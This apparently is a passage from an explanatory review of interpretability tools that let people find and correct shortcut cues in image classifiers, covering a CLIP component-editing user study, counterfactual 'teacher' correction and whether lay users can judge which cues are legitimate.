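A brush cannot separate a cat's texture from its shape, but the two may be easier to separate inside the network. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, tested a tool that splits CLIP's internal numbers into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognisable thing such as written text. The tool ranks the components by their contribution to an answer and shows example pictures for each. A slider $m$ then changes a component's activation from $a$ to

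$$a' = a(1+m)$$

An $m$ of −1 switches the component off, and an $m$ of 1 doubles it. Switching off the text component is like erasing every word in the picture without leaving holes.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used the tool in sessions of about 40 minutes. In one task, words placed on a picture made CLIP give the wrong label. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved CLIP's answer towards a lower-status job. Seven participants recognised the text problem and all eight recognised the gender bias. These rates are high, but participants could see the correct labels, and both cues were obvious in the pictures. One participant asked for a problem they could not have worked out on their own. The study also had no unbiased model, so it could not count false alarms.

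All eight participants corrected both errors, but one fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without working out what was wrong. A user can therefore get the desired answer without understanding the model, and the people who edited hotel reviews may have done the same.

Seven participants switched off suspicious components, while only two strengthened the components for the right answer. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the display encouraged this, because it ranked components by their contribution to the wrong answer. Only one participant understood what the slider did to the activation. Yet five pointed out limits to their conclusions without prompting. Even with access to the model's internals, one expert asked for "some sort of global score", measured over many pictures, to show how a local fix would affect the rest of the model.

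### What is left for lay users

Software can repeat edits, calculate averages and suggest cues. But measuring how much a model relies on a cue does not show whether the cue is legitimate, so a person still has to decide. A classroom is reasonable evidence that an adult is a teacher, but a driving system that needs a crosswalk to notice a pedestrian is dangerous. The decision depends on what the model is for, which its users may know better than its developers.

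One correction method in Delzer and Bender's comparison requires a simpler judgement. Software alters a picture until the classifier's label changes, and a "teacher" then labels the altered picture. If the classifier's label is now "smiling" but the teacher still labels the face unsmiling, the software must have changed something other than the smile, such as the watermark. The teacher does not need to understand the model or come up with a hypothesis. This method gave the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine collections, but the researchers used another neural network as the teacher, so the result does not show how well people would do as the teacher.

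Lay users could probably judge smiles and hospital tags. They would have more trouble with one of the medical collections, where a classifier has to distinguish two stages of ovarian follicle. It should rely on the number of cell layers, and the size of the follicle is a shortcut. Size looks like a sensible cue to anyone who does not know this, so a lay user could approve the model even after seeing a perfect measurement of how much it relies on size.

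The people who evaluated AttributionScanner, Koebler and colleagues' method and Labarta and colleagues' tool all had training in machine learning or data science. Researchers could test whether such systems help lay users by showing them a list of shortcuts and legitimate cues, with the model's measured reliance on each, and counting how many of each kind they reject. A comparison group would judge the same cues without the measurements.
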